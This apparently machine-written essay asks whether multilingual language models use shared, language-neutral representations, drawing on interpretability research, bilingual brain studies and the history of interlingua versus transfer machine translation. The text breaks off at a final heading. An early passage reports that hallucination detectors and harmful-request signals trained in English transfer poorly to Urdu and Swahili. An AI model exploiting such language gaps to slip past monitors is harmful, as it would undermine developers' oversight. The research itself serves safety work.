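# Interlingua, transfer and the bilingual mind as evidence about shared representations in language models

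## The question and the ideas it needs

A multilingual language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on text in many languages. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), it answers "grand" (large). It could have reached that answer in several ways. It may have gone from one French word to the other using a process specific to French. It may have translated the question into English, arrived at "large", and translated that back. Or it may have represented the ideas of "small" and "opposite" in a form that belongs to neither language, and produced a French word only at the end.

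Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, processes French, English and Chinese. They found mostly shared machinery for the three languages, with English as a sort of default for the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account of the work for general readers, describes the alternatives as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" side by side, or one core for both. Findings from other models vary. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how models represent negation, describes the evidence for language-neutral representations as "mixed": some groups find internal spaces that lean towards English, and others find grammatical concepts shared by very different languages.

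This question is older than language models. Builders of translation systems argued for decades over whether to translate through a language-neutral representation of meaning (an interlingua) or by rules specific to each pair of languages (transfer). Psychologists had a similar debate about whether people understand a second language through their first or reach its meaning directly.

### What depends on the answer

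Developers do most of their safety work in English. If a model stores a fact in one place and uses it for every language, correcting it in English should also correct it in Swahili. If the model stores a separate copy for each language, someone has to correct each copy.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*. Knowledge editing directly changes a model's internal numbers so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. They made the edits in English, then checked in five languages how often the new answer had become more probable than the old one. With the AlphaEdit method, on a standard set of test facts, the figure was 97% in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50%, so the edits may have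 carried over very little to Urdu.

However, a failed edit does not prove that the model stores the fact separately for each language. Verma and colleagues themselves note that these methods change a layer that may not be where the fact is stored. Some changes do transfer between languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model is made to forget something in a weaker language, the forgetting can transfer substantially to stronger ones.

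The same problem arises with monitors. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, trained small classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether its answer to a question was wrong. They scored these detectors on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On questions about capital cities in Urdu, detectors trained in Urdu averaged 70 across four models, while those trained only in English averaged 52. Detectors trained on all five of the study's languages averaged 67 in Urdu. The models' activity therefore contained a usable signal in Urdu that the English-trained detectors missed.

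For Swahili, the answer seems to depend on the model. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked in Swahili for the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests in English. They recovered part of it in a Llama model and none in Mistral or Qwen 2.5. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) argues that interventions in one language may carry over predictably to related languages, with side effects that developers could anticipate.

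### From text to hidden states and back

When a model receives the French question, a component called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. "Petit" might be one token, while "contraire" (opposite) takes several in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Text in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, tends to break into more tokens, and each of those tokens appears less often in training. The model then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token.

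These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a part called attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a part called a multilayer perceptron, which processes the information at each position separately. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. In the early layers, the vector at "petit" mostly reflects that word. By the last layer, the vector at the end of the question must contain enough information to pick out "grand".

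The output step compares this last hidden state with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary and gives each token w a score s(w). It then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 4 for "grand", 2 for "gros" (fat, big) and 1 for "big". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

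The model applies this procedure to French, English and Urdu alike, using the same layers with the same numbers in them. Engineers don't set aside any part of the model for a particular language. Any sharing or separation between languages develops during training, so researchers have to look for it in the hidden states.

### First and second languages

In research on human bilinguals, the L1 is the language a person learned first, and an L2 is one learned later. *A Semantic Model to Study Neural Organization of Language in Bilingualism* lists as a basic problem of the field whether an L2 uses the same neural structures as the L1. The question concerns most people in the world, since most are proficient in more than one language.

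Balanced bilinguals command both languages about equally well. Unbalanced bilinguals have a dominant language, which is usually but not always the L1. For example, a child who speaks Turkish at home and goes to school in German may end up dominant in German. The difference affects how a speaker gets from a word to its meaning. An English speaker in the first month of a Spanish course may well get from "perro" to the idea of a dog through the English word, which is called L1 mediation. A fluent speaker may go straight from "perro" to the idea, which is called concept mediation, so evidence from balanced bilinguals need not hold for beginners. The word "dog" can also become active in a fluent speaker's mind even when understanding "perro" doesn't depend on it. Psychologists call this co-activation, and it is easy to mistake for L1 mediation.

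Many language models, like unbalanced bilinguals, have a dominant language. It is commonly English, because English commonly makes up most of their training text. "L1" (first language) would be a poor name for it, because developers usually mix the languages from the start of training.

### The same geometry in different coordinates

Neuroscientists and model researchers both treat meanings as positions in a space. Each axis of the space can be one number in a model's hidden state or the firing rate of one neuron. The pattern of distances between meanings is called the semantic geometry.

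Two languages can share a geometry, in the sense that the distances between their words match, without sharing coordinates. In a toy case with two numbers per word, "dog" is at (1, 0) and "cat" is at (0.8, 0.6), so the distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.6²), or about 0.63. The Spanish words are the same points rotated by 90 degrees, which sends any point (x, y) to (−y, x). This puts "perro" at (0, 1) and "gato" at (−0.6, 0.8), which are also about 0.63 apart. But "dog" and "perro" are at right angles to each other, as unrelated directions are, and 1.41 apart. A search for the nearest neighbour of "dog" would therefore find "cat" before "perro".

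This rotation is enough to make a tool built for English fail on Spanish. A dog detector that reads only the first number gets 1 for "dog" and 0.8 for "cat", which is the right order with a small gap. In Spanish it gets 0 for "perro" and −0.6 for "gato". Both fall below any threshold that separates the English words, so the detector misses "perro". A detector that read the second number would work on Spanish exactly as well as the original works on English. Neuroscientists call the directions along which a system extracts information readout axes, and here the two languages need different ones. Someone who knew the angle could also turn all the Spanish words back by 90 degrees and keep the English detector. With real languages, someone would first have to find the rotation, and the languages may not line up after a single one.

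Datta and colleagues explain their results with a more extreme example. In it, a model's wrong answers in English cluster around −5 on some scale and its correct ones around 5, while in Urdu the wrong ones cluster around 10 and the correct ones around −10. Wrong and correct answers separate almost perfectly within each language, yet the English threshold misclassifies nearly every Urdu answer. Their measured score of 52 seems to reflect a milder failure. A fully reversed signal would push the score towards 0, whereas a score near 50 is expected when the English axis is unrelated to the Urdu one, as in the rotation.

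Something similar may happen in people. Xinyuan Yan, Sameer Sheth and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in four epilepsy patients who spoke English and Spanish. The neurons were in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. The study's preprint, *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, describes the patients as balanced bilinguals. Most neurons responded differently in the two languages, while the relations between concepts stayed fairly stable, according to Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?*. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* reports that the words for dog and cat, for example, kept similar relative positions in English and Spanish. Four patients is a very small sample, and all of them spoke the same two languages.

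### What "shared" can mean

The rotation example shows why "the two languages share a representation" is too loose to test. It can mean that the same parts are active in both. Brain imaging supports this for bilinguals. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* states that a person's two familiar languages evoke activity in the same core set of regions, but that it remains unclear what the activity reflects. A region that only tracked loudness, for example, would respond to both languages without representing meaning.

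It can also mean that the geometry is the same, which does not require the same parts. If each coordinate in the toy case is the firing of one neuron, "dog" drives only the first neuron and "perro" only the second, but the distances still match.

It can also mean that the same parts cause the output. Observation alone can't establish this, so a researcher has to change the activity and see whether the answers change in both languages. The "petit" experiment shows the difference between activity and influence. Lindsey and colleagues worked with features, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to an identifiable property, such as plural number. Of 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in French, English and Chinese, but only 10 had enough influence on the answer to stay in the simplified causal diagram for all three.

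Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, test similarity and causation separately. They first show that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar hidden states in the middle layers. That similarity alone could be a by-product of training that the model doesn't use. They then intervene on those states in one language and find predictable changes in the output in another, which is why they think the model uses the shared space.

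It can also be unclear whose representations are being compared. French and Chinese may share a representation within one system, such as a model or a person's brain. It is a different claim that the representation is the same in every system. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared systems in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, and found that models trained on different languages arrive at similar spaces, especially in their middle layers. They also used brain scans of people who heard the same story in English, Chinese or French, none of whom needed to be bilingual. A statistical model fitted to listeners of one language could predict brain activity in listeners of another.

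In contrast, *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that bilingual and English-only models differ in where they place English concepts, such as "wedding dress", in relation to a set of contrasts in meaning. It describes 40 models, in which each bilingual model learned English and one of eight other languages. In all 32 comparisons, bilingual models differed from English-only models by more than English-only models differed among themselves when only the random starting point of training changed. So a model can handle two languages with one set of parameters and still represent English concepts differently from an English-only model. The two results are compatible if the broad layout of concepts is similar across systems while the details depend on the languages each one has learned.

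### Four views of the route

On the interlingua view, "petit" leads to a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language, and that representation leads to "grand". *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a three-stage version of this view that several groups have proposed for language models. The first stage maps the input language into a shared concept space, the second processes the concepts, and the third maps the result into the output language.

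On the transfer view, each pair of languages has its own links, with no common level of meaning. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) raises the possibility that a multilingual network merely places language-specific regions side by side, which is the nearest equivalent in a model.

On the go-between view, the model works through a dominant language, so a model trained mostly on English answers the French question by way of English. Translators call such a language a pivot. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports "pivot language representations", but it uses the phrase for representations that are nearly identical across languages, with language-specific decoding in later layers. This is at least as close to an interlingua as to a pivot in the translators' sense.

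On the modulated view, French and English draw on the same meanings, but each language alters them somewhat. Chen (2026) proposes this for people in *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations*, based on brain scans of English-Chinese bilinguals who read stories in both languages. The representations were largely the same, with finer differences that depended systematically on the language of the text.

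## The case for translating through language-neutral meaning

In July 1949 Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, sent some 30 acquaintances *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), a memorandum on whether computers could translate. Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, considers it probably the most influential publication of the early days of machine translation. Weaver compared languages to tall closed towers on a common foundation. People who shout from one tower to another can hardly hear each other, but those who go down to the basement can talk easily. He suggested that the way to translate from Chinese to Arabic might therefore be to go down from Chinese to "the real but as yet undiscovered universal language" and come up again in Arabic.

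Weaver's evidence that languages share a common basis was a story from the war. A mathematician had put a Turkish message of about 100 words into cipher, and a colleague recovered it by the next day without knowing Turkish or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver guessed that the colleague had used the frequencies of letters and letter combinations. From this he inferred that all languages have some statistical properties in common, which he already thought likely because people everywhere have similar brains and needs. But the story is weak evidence for shared meaning, because the colleague recovered the text without understanding it, so regularities of spelling must have been enough.

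The memorandum also contains a different idea, closer to the go-between view. In 1947 Weaver had written to the mathematician Norbert Wiener that he could treat a Russian article as "really written in English" but coded in strange symbols. Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for a mechanical scheme.

### Writing meaning down

R. H. Richens tried to construct the universal language. His *Interlingual Machine Translation* (1958) describes an interlingua with between 50 and 100 basic elements, such as "cause", "animal", "desire" and "contrariety" (being opposite). Bonds link the elements into a network. One kind of bond joins a thing to its qualities, so "black dog" and "canine blackness" have the same representation. The other kind joins two things through a relation. "Somebody thinking about animals" is represented by "mankind", "cognition" and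 "animal", with labels showing which of them does the thinking. Giving is represented as causing somebody to possess something.

Combining elements saves vocabulary. In English, "horse", "stallion", "mare", "colt" and their equivalents for cattle and sheep add up to twelve words. Richens replaced them with seven elements: one for each species, plus "sex", "male", "youth" and "contrariety". A mare is a horse that has a sex and is not male. But Richens couldn't define a dog this way, so he proposed a numbered subcategory, "animal 359". For many ordinary nouns, his interlingua would have been a long list of numbered concepts.

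He also explained why English could not replace a formal interlingua. Chinese and Japanese nouns often leave open whether there is one thing or several. Someone translating from Chinese to Japanese through English has to choose singular or plural, although neither the original nor the translation needs the choice. A formal interlingua can leave the number open.

R. A. Fairthorne, who heard Richens present the work, pointed out that any set of languages has two possible interlinguas. One makes every distinction that any of the languages makes, and the other makes only the distinctions that all of them share. The first would have to specify grammatical number for every Chinese noun, and the second would discard number even between English and French. Richens answered that his interlingua was more general than either, because he had not derived it by comparing languages and he meant it to cover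 concepts that no language had yet expressed.

### The triangle and the arithmetic

According to Hutchins (1984), nearly all machine translation systems until the late 1960s used direct translation, without going through a language-neutral meaning. Every part of the program was designed for one pair of languages, usually Russian and English. The program looked up the words, resolved ambiguities by checking nearby words, and rearranged the result.

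The Vauquois triangle compares this method with the alternatives. It is named after Bernard Vauquois, who led machine translation research at Grenoble from the early 1960s. The source text is at the bottom left corner and the target text is at the bottom right. Analysis goes up the left side, turning the source text into increasingly abstract structures, and generation goes down the right side, turning such structures back into text. A system can cross from left to right at any height, and the higher it crosses, the shorter the distance.

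The Spanish for "I like Mary" is "María me gusta a mí" (literally, "Mary pleases me"). Unless someone has written a special routine for this verb, a direct system replaces the words one by one and wrongly produces something like "Yo gusto María". A transfer system first identifies a subject ("I"), a verb ("like") and an object ("Mary"). A rule written for English and Spanish then replaces "like" with "gustar" and makes Mary the subject. An interlingua system analyzes the sentence further, into a structure that records only that the speaker feels the liking and that Mary is the person liked. The Spanish generator has its own information that "gustar" takes the liked person as its subject, so the system needs no rule specific to English and Spanish as a pair.

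Vauquois (1976) argued in *Automatic Translation* that the deeper the level of analysis, the easier the transfer. At the ideal limit, one structure would represent all the paraphrases of a sentence in all languages, leaving nothing to transfer. His own group had tried to get close to this limit and later changed its approach.

The best-known argument for an interlingua is a count of the parts. With n languages, an interlingua system needs one analyser and one generator for each language. A transfer system needs these too, plus a transfer module for every ordered pair, because French to Russian takes different rules from Russian to French:

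Interlingua: 2n modules

Transfer: n + n + n(n − 1) = n(n + 1) modules

For nine languages, the number of official languages the European Community had in the late 1980s, an interlingua system needs 18 modules and a transfer system needs 90. A tenth language would add 2 modules to the interlingua system and 20 to the transfer system (an analyser, a generator and 18 transfer modules).

The count doesn't reflect how hard each module is to write. A transfer module for Spanish and Portuguese might be quite small, while an analyser that has to reach neutral meaning is harder to build than one that stops at grammar. The count also gives a neutral representation no advantage over a pivot language. Translating among nine languages through English would need only 16 programs, eight into English and eight out of it, and the Dutch DLT project got similar savings from a modified Esperanto. The case for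 neutral meaning therefore also needs Richens's point that an ordinary language used as a pivot forces choices that the source and target languages may not require.

### Systems that translated through meaning

Few early systems translated through a fully language-neutral representation. Boitet (1988), in *Bernard Vauquois' contribution to the theory and practice of building MT systems*, names only one before 1980 with a vocabulary of language-independent concepts. That system, TITUS, came from the French textile institute and translated textile abstracts, and its users had to write in a strictly controlled, unambiguous language. The Grenoble system used universal symbols for grammatical relations but took its words from a natural language, so it still needed a bilingual dictionary.

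Bonnie Dorr's UNITRAN, which translated between English, Spanish and German, was a more ambitious attempt. Dorr (1994), in *Machine Translation Divergences*, represents meaning as a lexical conceptual structure, a form she adapted from the linguist Ray Jackendoff. It builds sentences out of a few basic types of event and relation. For "John went happily to school", the structure is:

[Event GO ([Thing JOHN], [Path TO ([Position AT ([Thing JOHN], [Location SCHOOL])])], [Manner HAPPILY])]

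In words, John moves along a path that ends with John being at school, and he does so happily. The program builds this structure by combining dictionary entries. The entry for "go" contains the same structure with blanks for the traveller and the destination, which "John" and "school" fill, and "happily" attaches as a modifier.

To produce a sentence, the program applies general rules that turn the events in the structure into verbs, things into nouns, paths into prepositional phrases and manners into adverbs. With a Spanish dictionary, these rules give "Juan fue felizmente a la escuela". The past tense has to come from elsewhere, because the structure above would be the same for "John goes happily to school".

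The general rules fail when two languages package the same meaning differently. Dorr calls these cases divergences and sorts those that arise from the properties of words into seven types:

| Type | English | Spanish or German | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thematic | I like Mary | María me gusta a mí | Mary pleases me |
| Promotional | John usually goes home | Juan suele ir a casa | John tends to go home |
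| Demotional | I like eating | Ich esse gern | I eat likingly |
| Structural | John entered the house | Juan entró en la casa | John entered in the house |
| Conflational | I stabbed John | Yo le di puñaladas a Juan | I gave knife-wounds to John |
| Categorial | I am hungry | Ich habe Hunger | I have hunger |
| Lexical | John broke into the room | Juan forzó la entrada al cuarto | John forced entry to the room |

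Dorr solved this by putting a marker in the dictionary entry of the word that caused the difference. The marker on "gustar" swaps the usual positions of the two people, whether the sentence came from English or German. UNITRAN therefore contained information specific to Spanish but none specific to the Spanish-English pair, as the interlingua view requires. Dorr set aside cases where two languages convey different information rather than the same information in a different form.

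UNITRAN was very limited as a practical translation system. Radzinski (1994), who reviewed Dorr's book on the system in *Machine Translation* while working for Tovna, a translation company, counted only 305 English verb roots and estimated that a basic system needed about ten times as many. Most of the test sentences had fewer than ten words. Dorr reported that the program took close to three hours to translate the German for "John broke into the room" into Spanish.

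Radzinski also argued that some of the divergences came from Dorr's theory of grammar. If "eat" is the main verb of "I like to eat" and "like" is a kind of auxiliary, then the English and German main verbs already match, and an interlingua has much less to reconcile. This is a good objection to the two types in which a verb in one language corresponds to an adverb in the other, but it does not apply to the "gustar" or knife-wounds examples.

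The KANT system at Carnegie Mellon University got much further by limiting what people could write. Caterpillar used it to translate technical manuals for its earth-moving machines. Its writers worked in a restricted English with an approved vocabulary and grammar, and a checking program flagged sentences that broke the rules or had more than one reading. KANT turned each accepted sentence into a network of concepts and their roles, using stored knowledge about the subject, and generated the other languages from that network. Much of its success came from the restrictions, as with TITUS. The interlingua needed only the distinctions that matter in manuals, and the writers had already removed much of the ambiguity.

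Philips took a different approach with Rosetta, a research system for Dutch, English and Spanish. Its linguists wrote the grammars together, so that every rule in one had a partner with the same meaning in the others. To translate a Dutch sentence into English, the program worked out which Dutch rules would build it and in what order, then applied the partner rules of English. The record of these rules was the interlingua, so nobody had to invent a list of basic concepts. But the record is neutral only among the languages whose grammars the linguists have matched. If a new language makes a distinction that the others lack, the linguists may have to revise all the existing grammars, so adding it could take more work than writing the two modules counted in the arithmetic.

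### An interlingua that nobody designed

Google's engineers faced the problem of too many language pairs again with neural networks. They supported more than 100 languages, so a separate network for each ordered pair would have meant about 10,000 networks. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a single network on many pairs at once. It had one encoder, which turned the source sentence into vectors, and one decoder, which wrote the translation from them. The only addition was a marker at the start of the input indicating which language to produce.

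Sharing one network lowered translation quality somewhat. When Johnson and colleagues replaced twelve single-pair networks with one network the same size as each of them, BLEU scores fell by 5.6% on average. With a network about two and a half times as large, the loss was 2.5%. BLEU is a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of a human translation.

The network could also translate between language pairs that were absent from its training, which is called zero-shot translation. Johnson and colleagues trained one model on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, then had it translate Portuguese directly into Spanish. It scored 21.6. A second model, trained on both pairs in both directions, scored 24.8. Translating through English with two ordinary networks scored 30.9, and a network trained on Portuguese–Spanish examples scored 31.5. After a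 fairly small amount of Portuguese–Spanish training, the second model scored 31.8.

A network with a completely separate route for each pair could not have done this, so the result counts against the transfer view in its purest form. The second model's higher score is also evidence against it, because the extra training that helped was on translation out of Spanish and into Portuguese, the opposite of what the test required. However, zero-shot translation worked much less well between unrelated languages. From Spanish to Japanese, it scored 9.1, about half the 18.0 that the same model reached by going through English in two steps.

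Johnson and colleagues then examined a model trained on English–Japanese and English–Korean translation. They took 74 sentences that existed in all three languages and had the model translate each version into the other two, recording the mixture of encoder vectors passed to the decoder at every step. When they plotted the resulting 9,978 vectors, those from sentences with the same meaning clustered together, whatever the languages. They took this as evidence of an interlingua.

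In the first Portuguese–Spanish model, however, many zero-shot translations formed a large cluster away from the pairs that the model had trained on, and these translations tended to be worse. Across sentences, distance from the trained pairs had a correlation of −0.42 with the BLEU score, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in quality. That fits the idea that translation works better when the model treats a new pair like a familiar one, but it does not prove that the shared position causes the better translation. The experiments also cannot rule out the go-between view, because English was in every training pair and the common space could have been closer to English than to the other languages.

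Researchers found that later systems of this type often translated into the wrong language when given an untrained pair. The reason may be the training data. In the first Portuguese–Spanish model, Portuguese input always came with English output, so the network could learn to write English whenever it received Portuguese and make little use of the marker. This mistake is compatible with shared meaning, since a correct English translation still has the right content. But it shows that the choice of output language can depend on the source language, which a strictly neutral representation would have hidden. The design ruled out strict neutrality anyway, because the marker was part of the source text and the encoder's vectors had to carry the requested language to the decoder along with the meaning.

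### A neutral space built on purpose

Researchers at Meta have since trained networks specifically to place translations at the same point. *SONAR* (2023) introduced a space in which one vector represents a whole sentence, written or spoken. As *The Future of AI* (2025) describes Meta's Large Concept Model (2024), an encoder turns each sentence into a SONAR vector, from text in over 200 languages or speech in 76. The core of the model does its language modelling only on these vectors. A decoder then turns its output into text or speech, and the same vector can be decoded into different languages. This is close to the design Richens wanted, with a learned vector in place of his network of elements.

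In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to SONAR that covers 4,200 language varieties. They started with 200 languages and trained an encoder to compress each sentence into one vector from which a decoder could produce a translation. They also trained it to place the vectors of translations close together and far from those of other sentences, including some that were deliberately similar but wrong. For the remaining languages, they trained a new encoder to match the vector that the first encoder had given each sentence's translation.

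The training here makes the coordinates match as well as the geometry, unlike in the rotation example, so a tool built for one language should work in the others. To test this, Janeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the topics of French sentences. In 199 other languages, it kept on average 99.4% of its French accuracy, compared with 92.3% with the original SONAR.

They also built Spectrum, a language model that takes these sentence vectors as input and was trained only on English. It answered English multiple-choice questions about passages in 122 language varieties with 61.9% accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B, the ordinary model from which they built its decoder, got 53.0% when it read the passages directly, and the larger Llama 3.1 8B got 63.1%. The 8B model is the fairer comparison on size, because Spectrum has about 9.5 billion parameters without counting the sentence encoder.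 Spectrum therefore did about as well as an ordinary model of similar size, although its ability in other languages came entirely from the encoder. It had a larger lead in classifying topics, but it had trained on English examples from those tests. In an earlier test of choosing the right ending for a passage, Spectrum beat the smaller Llama by nearly ten points in low-resource languages and did somewhat worse in English.

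Spectrum is only half an interlingua system because it takes in language-neutral vectors but outputs ordinary English tokens, whereas the Large Concept Model used neutral vectors for both input and output. Janeiro and colleagues also built the vector space from a Llama model trained mostly on English, and every translation pair used to align the first 200 languages included English. The resulting vectors work across languages, but the other languages may have been fitted to positions that suited English.

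These systems are good evidence that a nearly language-neutral space is possible and useful. They are weaker evidence about ordinary language models, which learn only to predict text and get no reward for placing translations close together. In 2026, researchers proposed the interlingua hypothesis that such models develop a similar space anyway.

Even when an encoder is trained to represent languages in a common space, related languages help each other much more than unrelated ones. Janeiro and colleagues trained encoders on some groups of languages and tested them on languages they had left out. Including relatives of the left-out languages in training cut the error rate in finding a sentence's translation by up to 20 percentage points. When the left-out languages came from other families, the error rate fell by only 2 to 5 points. Adding unrelated families also made the encoder worse at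 the languages it already covered, because the languages competed for the same parameters.

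## The case for rules specific to each pair of languages

Builders of transfer systems would have expected related languages to help each other more than unrelated ones. They thought the work of translation depends on the two languages involved, and that a good system does only the work that pair requires.

### Words that do not match

German has two common words for "wall". "Wand" is usually the wall of a room, and "Mauer" is a wall of brick or stone, like the one that divided Berlin. Spanish has two words for "fish". According to the website Translation, Theory and Technology, "pez" is the fish that swims and "pescado" is the fish ready for the frying pan. *Machine Translation Engines* (1994), a textbook chapter, has more examples. Spanish separates inside corners ("rincón") from outside corners ("esquina"), and German has one verb for people eating ("essen") and another for animals ("fressen").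 Japanese uses different verbs for wearing something on different parts of the body.

Adding a language to an interlingua system can mean revising the existing modules, as with Rosetta, unless the designer arbitrarily treats one language's distinctions as basic. Suppose a system translates between English and French and has a single concept, WALL, for "wall" and "mur". Its engineers then add German and replace WALL with two concepts, ROOM-WALL and BUILT-WALL. The English analyser, which previously only had to look up "wall", now needs rules that assign "The picture hangs on the wall" to one concept and "The cat jumped over the wall" to the other. The French analyser needs similar rules for "mur", and both generators need new entries, so the engineers have to revise all four existing modules. The system must now also choose between the two concepts whenever it translates "wall" into French,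 even though the French is "mur" either way.

In a transfer system, the English analyser still passes on the word "wall" and its grammatical role, and the English–French module still replaces "wall" with "mur". Only the new English–German module needs a rule for choosing between "Wand" and "Mauer", so the older modules don't have to change. The disadvantage is repetition, because the French–German module needs its own rule for "mur", and in a system with nine languages, up to eight modules might need a rule for the same German distinction.

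*Automated Translation at Grenoble University* (Vauquois and Boitet, 1985) gives a real rule of this type for translating "look" into French. The rule uses the preposition that goes with the verb to select "regarder" for "look at", "chercher" for "look for", "s'occuper" for "look after" or "ressembler" for "look like". (The printed version swaps the last two.) The rule is just four lines long, but it works only for English to French.

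### Decisions a pair can skip

Japanese has different words for an older and a younger brother. If an interlingua for English, French and Japanese includes this distinction, the analyser has to work out whether the brother in "Sam's brother has already left" is older or younger than Sam. The sentence doesn't include this information, and a French translation doesn't require it. *Machine Translation Engines* points out that a transfer rule can simply replace "brother" with "frère".

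The same can be true of a whole sentence. Hutchins (1978), in *Machine Translation and Machine-Aided Translation*, gives the example "The police followed the man with binoculars", where only context can settle who had the binoculars. The French "La police a suivi l'homme avec des jumelles" is ambiguous in the same way, so a transfer system can translate the sentence without deciding who had them. A program that has to represent the meaning would need to choose a reading, and might choose the wrong one.

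Transfer systems can also keep information about a sentence's form. "It was the printer that was serviced yesterday" and "It was yesterday that the printer was serviced" describe the same event with different emphasis. An interlingua that records only the event would lose this difference. Designers could add emphasis to the interlingua, but they would need a way to describe it that worked for every language.

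### Why the Grenoble group changed its mind

The Grenoble group tried something close to an interlingua before it turned to transfer. Its first system, CETA, converted each sentence into a formal notation that the group called a "pivot language". Between 1967 and 1971 the group tested CETA on about 400,000 words of Russian mathematics and physics, translating them into French.

Only the grammar of this notation was neutral. For a sentence meaning "The formula explains the frequent appearance of the neutron", CETA discarded the categories of noun, verb and adjective. It represented "frequent" as a property of the appearing, and the appearing as something the neutron does. The French generator could then choose between the noun "apparition" and a clause with the verb "apparaître". But the notation still took its words from natural languages, so CETA was already translating vocabulary by transfer.

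Hutchins reports that the group assessed CETA in 1971 and found that the system translated only 42% of sentences correctly and that readers could understand only 61%. Boitet, who later worked in the group, remembers the translations more favourably. He writes that when he first saw them in October 1970, they were good enough to tempt him to look for another research area.

More than half of the incorrect sentences resulted from problems the group could easily have fixed, such as typing errors, insufficient computer capacity and program faults. So fewer than 29% of all sentences failed because of deeper problems in the system. Many of these failures occurred because the system was too rigid. If the dictionary lacked a word, every later stage worked less well, and if the program could not parse one small part of a sentence, it rejected the whole analysis and translated word for word instead.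 The parser also wasted computation on partial analyses that proved useless.

The rigidity is some evidence against an interlingua, because a program that has to reach neutral meaning before it can translate has more chances to fail, although a transfer system with the same parser would have had many of the same problems. The group also found that CETA had discarded useful information, such as which noun was the subject and whether the verb was passive. Boitet gives the example "many equations are solved by iteration". A good French version is "beaucoup d'équations se résolvent par itération" (literally, "many equations solve themselves by iteration"), but a generator cannot match a passive with this construction if the analysis has not kept the fact that the verb was passive. He adds that nobody had a satisfactory universal description of tense and aspect, the part of grammar that distinguishes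 "I was eating" from "I ate".

METALS, a German–English system built at the University of Texas on similar principles, had a further problem. Hutchins (1982) explains in *The Evolution of Machine Translation Systems* that it gave "He ignored her" and "He took no notice of her" different representations, although they mean the same thing. Its analysis therefore went deep enough to lose information about form without giving paraphrases the same representation.

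In 1971 the Grenoble group had to change computers and used the change to redesign its system. The new system, later called Ariane-78, analysed a text at several levels and kept all the results in one structure. This structure recorded how the words grouped into phrases, which phrase was the subject, who did what to whom, and relations such as cause. If the program could not work out the deepest relations in part of a sentence, it could translate that part from a shallower level. The structure also showed whether the English was passive, and the French generator could use this information.

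Vauquois and Boitet describe the method as a combination of transfer and interlingua techniques, and the size of the grammars supports this description. In the Russian–French system, only 380 of the 5,880 lines of grammar, or about 6%, converted Russian structures into French ones. In the English–Malay system, 600 of the 8,190 lines, or about 7%, converted English structures into Malay ones. Tense, aspect and the choice between "a" and "the" were among the things that still needed rules specific to each pair.

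These figures leave out the bilingual dictionaries, which contained most of the other pair-specific information. They still weaken the argument from counting modules, because the transfer modules, whose number grows fastest as languages are added, can have very small grammars. They also show how much the transfer side had borrowed from its opponents, since the grammatical part of transfer was small because the analysis had already removed most of the differences between the languages. CETA is therefore fairly good evidence that form matters in translation, but it is little evidence about whether a neutral vocabulary could work, because the group never built one.

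### Eurotra

The European Community adopted a transfer design for Eurotra, its machine translation research programme. Maegaard (1995), in *EUROTRA, History and Results*, describes the goal as an advanced system for all the Community's official working languages. Research groups in the member states would write the analysers and generators and keep the transfer modules, 72 for nine languages, as simple as possible.

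The Community approved the programme in November 1982 but did not sign enough contracts for the main work to begin until autumn 1985. The official objective was a prototype that industry could develop further, but the programme ended in November 1992 without one.

Oakley (1995), in *To Do the Right Thing for the Wrong Reason; the EUROTRA Experience*, blames Eurotra's failure to produce a working system more on the choice of people than on the choice of transfer. Academics ran the work and put too much effort into grammar and too little into dictionaries and the needs of users. They did almost nothing to measure performance. Oakley thinks an experienced software company, with academic advice, could have built a working system. He also credits Eurotra with creating a community of language researchers across Europe. A Danish centre built on Eurotra's work to produce PaTrans, which translates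 patents from English into Danish.

Eurotra is therefore a poor test of the transfer view. An interlingua project with the same priorities would probably have run short of dictionaries too. But a transfer design makes this shortage worse, because it needs a bilingual dictionary for every pair. The Commission's existing system, Systran, descended from the older direct method and had much weaker linguistic foundations. Oakley attributes its good performance against more modern competitors to years of work on its dictionaries. This suggests that a large vocabulary mattered more than the choice between transfer and an interlingua.

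### Replies from the interlingua side

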